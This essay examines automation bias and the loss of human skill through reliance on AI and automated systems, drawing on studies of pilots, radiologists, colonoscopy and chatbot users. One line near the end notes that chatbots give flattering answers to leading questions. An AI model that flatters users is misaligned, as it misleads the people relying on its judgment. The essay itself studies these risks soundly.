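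Automation bias and the loss of skill can reinforce each other. People who defer to a machine get less practice at judging cases themselves. They then become worse at spotting the machine's mistakes and have less reason to trust their own view when it differs, so they defer more. By then, deferring may even be sensible, because the machine is better at judging than they are.

Kaeser comes closest to describing automation bias when he warns that instruments may come to direct people's gaze, though he does not use the term there. A research project at FernUni Hagen (2023) defines automation bias as trusting a machine's suggestions against one's better knowledge. Kaeser's warning also covers people who never acquire that knowledge because the instrument has already determined where they look.

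### Following the machine

In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students fly a simple simulator while watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges showed that the prompt was wrong. Professional pilots made similar errors in a related experiment.

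Experience seems to protect people to some extent. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 percent right and the most experienced 46 percent. Beginners would probably make more mistakes without any advice too, so deference does not explain the whole difference. The result still fits the idea that less skilled people are easier to mislead, although even very experienced radiologists followed bad advice more than half the time.

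A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether training helps. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average and the others 85 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the difference reflects how much good advice helped. Doctors would also normally meet errors in far fewer than half their cases. Still, the training clearly did not fully protect the doctors from being misled by bad advice.

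### From the fist to the cockpit

Kaeser describes deskilling as one half of an ambiguity he calls "extending-replacing". He takes the idea from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who called technology both an extension and a self-amputation of the human being. A hammer extends the fist, but if an engineer builds a device with an artificial limb to swing the hammer, the hand only presses a button. In Kaeser's view, machines relieve people of both physical effort and physical skill. He notes that this affects office workers as well as manual workers.

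Some people wanted work to require less skill. Andrew Ure, a Scottish champion of the factory system, argued in 1835 that more skilful workers are more self-willed and intractable, and so less suitable as components of a mechanical system. He concluded that manufacturers should reduce the worker's task to vigilance and dexterity. Ure wanted control, and a firm might prefer an algorithm's score to a stubborn recruiter's judgment for a similar reason. But people are bad at staying vigilant for long. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

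Kaeser's main example is the airliner. In some failed early designs, the pilot had to flap with the arms or pedal. Human flight succeeded once engines and lift replaced muscle power. The pilot moved to the cockpit but still flew the aircraft, until automation turned the pilot into an operator. Kaeser relies on a field study by the French sociologist Victor Scardigli, who found that system designers believed they now possessed the experience of flying and could send instructions to pilots, their delegates on board. One interviewee told Scardigli that automatic safeguards made it possible to employ pilots who were less able to fly by hand. *Keeping skills sharp in the digital intelligence age*, an article by the consultancy Roland Berger, cites the American writer Nicholas Carr's estimate that pilots of big jets fly by hand for about three minutes of a long-haul flight.

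None of this shows that pilots have lost the skill, and flying became much safer over the decades when automation spread. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off more and more of the automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument reading were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. This supports Kaeser's thesis, although he puts the body at its centre and the skills that had faded were closer to judgment than to dexterity.

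They are also the skills a crew needs when the automation fails. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator the difficult ones, including emergencies, for which routine work no longer provides practice. In *Verantwortung KI* ("Responsibility: AI", 2020), a collection from the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences, Isabella Hermann and Günter Stock discuss the loss of competence in connection with what they call the "automation paradox".

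### What replacement frees

Frauke Rostalski, who writes in the same BBAW collection, asks whether people gain or lose freedom when they delegate decisions to technical systems. Kaeser thinks both can happen with devices in general. To his extending-replacing formula he adds a second, that "replacing" is also "releasing". In the age of the car, for example, people can walk by choice, and telecommunication brings out the value of talking face to face. People then voluntarily relearn something they could already do.

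Kaeser finds a similar movement in the workplace. Pilots faced with automated counterparts began to insist on the value of manual flying and personal experience. In her 1988 study of automated workplaces, Zuboff distinguished two uses of information technology. A firm can use it to *automate*, replacing the worker's body with a more controllable process. The same technology also records what happens in that process and reveals what had been opaque. Zuboff called this *informating*, and workers need experience to interpret what it reveals. Kaeser sees this as an ironic reversal of Ure, because employers now ask for the skills that Ure wanted to eliminate.

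The examples are weaker support than they look. Kaeser notes that pilots had reasons of status to defend manual flying, and one complained to Scardigli that the profession was no longer an elite. Kaeser leaves open whether automated systems and skilled pilots will strengthen each other, and reports that Scardigli doubted it because of the commercial pressure on airlines. Walking is an especially easy skill to keep, since nearly everyone learns it as a small child and practises it daily. A radiologist who has let a program read mammograms for ten years cannot resume reading them so easily.

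### Three months in Poland

The best-known measurement of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the share of patients in whom they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. From the end of 2021, four Polish centres had an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it in some examinations but not in others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that in examinations without AI, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4 percent of 795 in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

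The estimated drop was six percentage points, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.6 and 10.5. The researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, but the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI in London, pointed out that the centres' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired. The results with AI support this suspicion, because even then the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Perhaps the doctors' own searching had deteriorated so much that the system could not make up for it, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain the figure just as well.

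If using AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and kept waiting when the system was off. That habit would be easier to correct than a lost skill. It would also be automation bias that continued without the system, a good example of the persistence Kaeser had in mind when he rejected the off-switch objection.

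### Essays and questionnaires

The evidence on how chatbots affect thinking is more limited than the headlines suggest. The German media scholar Simanowski opens *Fortschrittsfalle KI* ("The AI Progress Trap", 2026) by stating that initial studies show AI is making people more stupid. In the Swiss newspaper article *Wie die künstliche Intelligenz das Denken verändert* ("How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Thinking"), Schnydrig and Schuppisser (2025) write that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study showed that people who rely too much on machines lose the ability to argue independently.

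That study, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), showed less. The researchers had 54 people from universities around Boston write short essays while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and after the first essay 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from their own text, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. People can be expected to remember little of a text that a machine largely wrote for them. Only a fourth session, in which just 18 participants swapped conditions, addressed whether the ChatGPT users had become worse at writing. Those who had previously used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had practised without tools.

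In a comment from early 2026, Milan Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in how the team reported its results. In the Schnydrig and Schuppisser article, the Zurich neuropsychologist Hennric Jokeit objects that lower brain activity does not show that an ability is wasting away. Writing by hand also takes more brain activity than typing, he says, but nobody gives up the keyboard for that reason.

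Michael Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68. Such a survey cannot show whether AI use caused the lower scores. People who dislike thinking things through may use chatbots more, and age or education may affect both AI use and critical thinking. The correlation is also unusually strong for this kind of research, so the questions about AI use and critical thinking probably measured some of the same attitudes.

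An experiment from January 2026 is more informative, though it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in research for the AI company Anthropic, had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Assistant users who asked for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster. The quiz came straight after one short session, so the lasting effect is unknown.

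In SocietyByte's *The underestimated automation* (2021), Reinhard Riedl credits Kaeser with the point that people also "automate" when they practise something until they can do it without thinking, and that a machine that takes over the task deprives them of the chance. Riedl adds that an internalised skill works more closely with conscious thought than an external machine does, so people also lose the more advanced thinking they could have built on it. On this account, beginners have more to lose than experts, although the word "deskilling" suggests the opposite.

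### Who would notice the error?

The loss of skill may not matter if the machine is reliable. Jokeit points out that his parents' generation knew the multiplication tables up to twenty by heart, and that mathematical standards have risen overall since pocket calculators arrived. He expects AI, too, to replace some abilities and make others possible. Gerlich replies that a calculator or a satnav takes over an isolated task, whereas ChatGPT intervenes in thinking itself.

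Calculator users still have to notice mistakes, though these are nearly always their own. A shopper who adds up three items at about 20 francs each and sees a total of 600 knows they mistyped something. People can do without long division, but they still need to know roughly what the answer should be. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah recalls the physicist Victor Weisskopf telling colleagues who brought him computer printouts that the computer understood the answer but he didn't think they did.

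Kaeser titled an August 2015 NZZ essay "Inkompetenzerkennungskompetenz", roughly "competence in recognising incompetence". The objection overlooks this ability. It is harder to maintain when using a chatbot than when using a calculator, because a chatbot's wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Gerlich says that the better a text sounds, the more people trust it, and the more they trust it, the more of the thinking they leave to it.

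But not every user has to keep the skill. In Poland, researchers noticed the fall in detection by comparing records, and a hospital could do the same routinely if its doctors performed some examinations without AI. In a 2024 review of 44 randomised trials, however, doctors found adenomas in about 45 percent of patients when they used AI and 37 percent when they did not, so patients examined without it would be less likely to have an adenoma found. Airlines avoid this problem by having pilots practise in simulators, and doctors could practise on recorded examinations.

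*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference paper, argues that people should avoid deskilling in "fundamental" skills, an idea it takes from debates about the aims of education. Using a calculator or a robot vacuum cleaner seems fine, but letting a language model choose whom to date or write one's first academic essay seems wrong. Even if the model always picked a suitable partner, many people would want to have made the choice themselves, so reliability alone cannot settle whether to delegate a decision.

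### Wanting what we can do

Kaeser's remedy starts from that kind of preference. An engineer could answer the old question of whether people can do what they want by building a better device. The new question is whether people want what they can do, and users have to answer it by comparing life with the device to life without it.

A driver who has moved to a new city can let the phone direct every journey. That is enough for a single trip to the airport, but someone who will live there for years may also want to know the city well enough to change plans on the way or give a visitor directions. In a 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used satnavs more over their lifetime had worse spatial memory when they navigated by themselves. Among the 13 they retested after three years, the heavier users had declined more. These samples are small,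 but drivers can easily practise finding their own way by looking at the map before leaving, driving familiar routes without directions and keeping the phone for the rest.

Asking a chatbot for advice is a harder case, because the skill that could be lost is judgment itself. Suppose someone wonders whether to lend a brother money. Kaeser would ask whether this person wants to be able to settle the matter without thinking about the brother. Someone who doesn't want that can still use the chatbot, but should first write down a provisional answer and the reasons for it. Gerlich likewise advises people to work out what they want to know before they ask. Simanowski adds that a leading question invites a flattering answer, so it is better to ask for the arguments for and against the loan than to ask whether refusing would be reasonable.

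In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for instance by having them make their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simply adding explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so companies competing for users have little reason to offer them.

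The remedy also assumes that users are free to choose, but the Polish doctors and most recruiters work with whatever their employer has bought. For them, the question has to go to managers, works councils and regulators. Simanowski wants schools to teach pupils how to operate new media, and also to ask what these media do to them and what they can do about it if they object. That would help with a difficulty in Kaeser's proposal, because someone who has never found their way without a phone has little idea what they would be choosing. In his 2026 essay, Kaeser borrows the Austrian novelist Robert Musil's phrase "sense of possibility" for the thought that things could be otherwise, and fears a future in which people have lost their imagination and do not miss it. Schools can make that less likely by having pupils find their way across town with a paper map, or write an essay by themselves,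 before they decide how much of either task to hand over.
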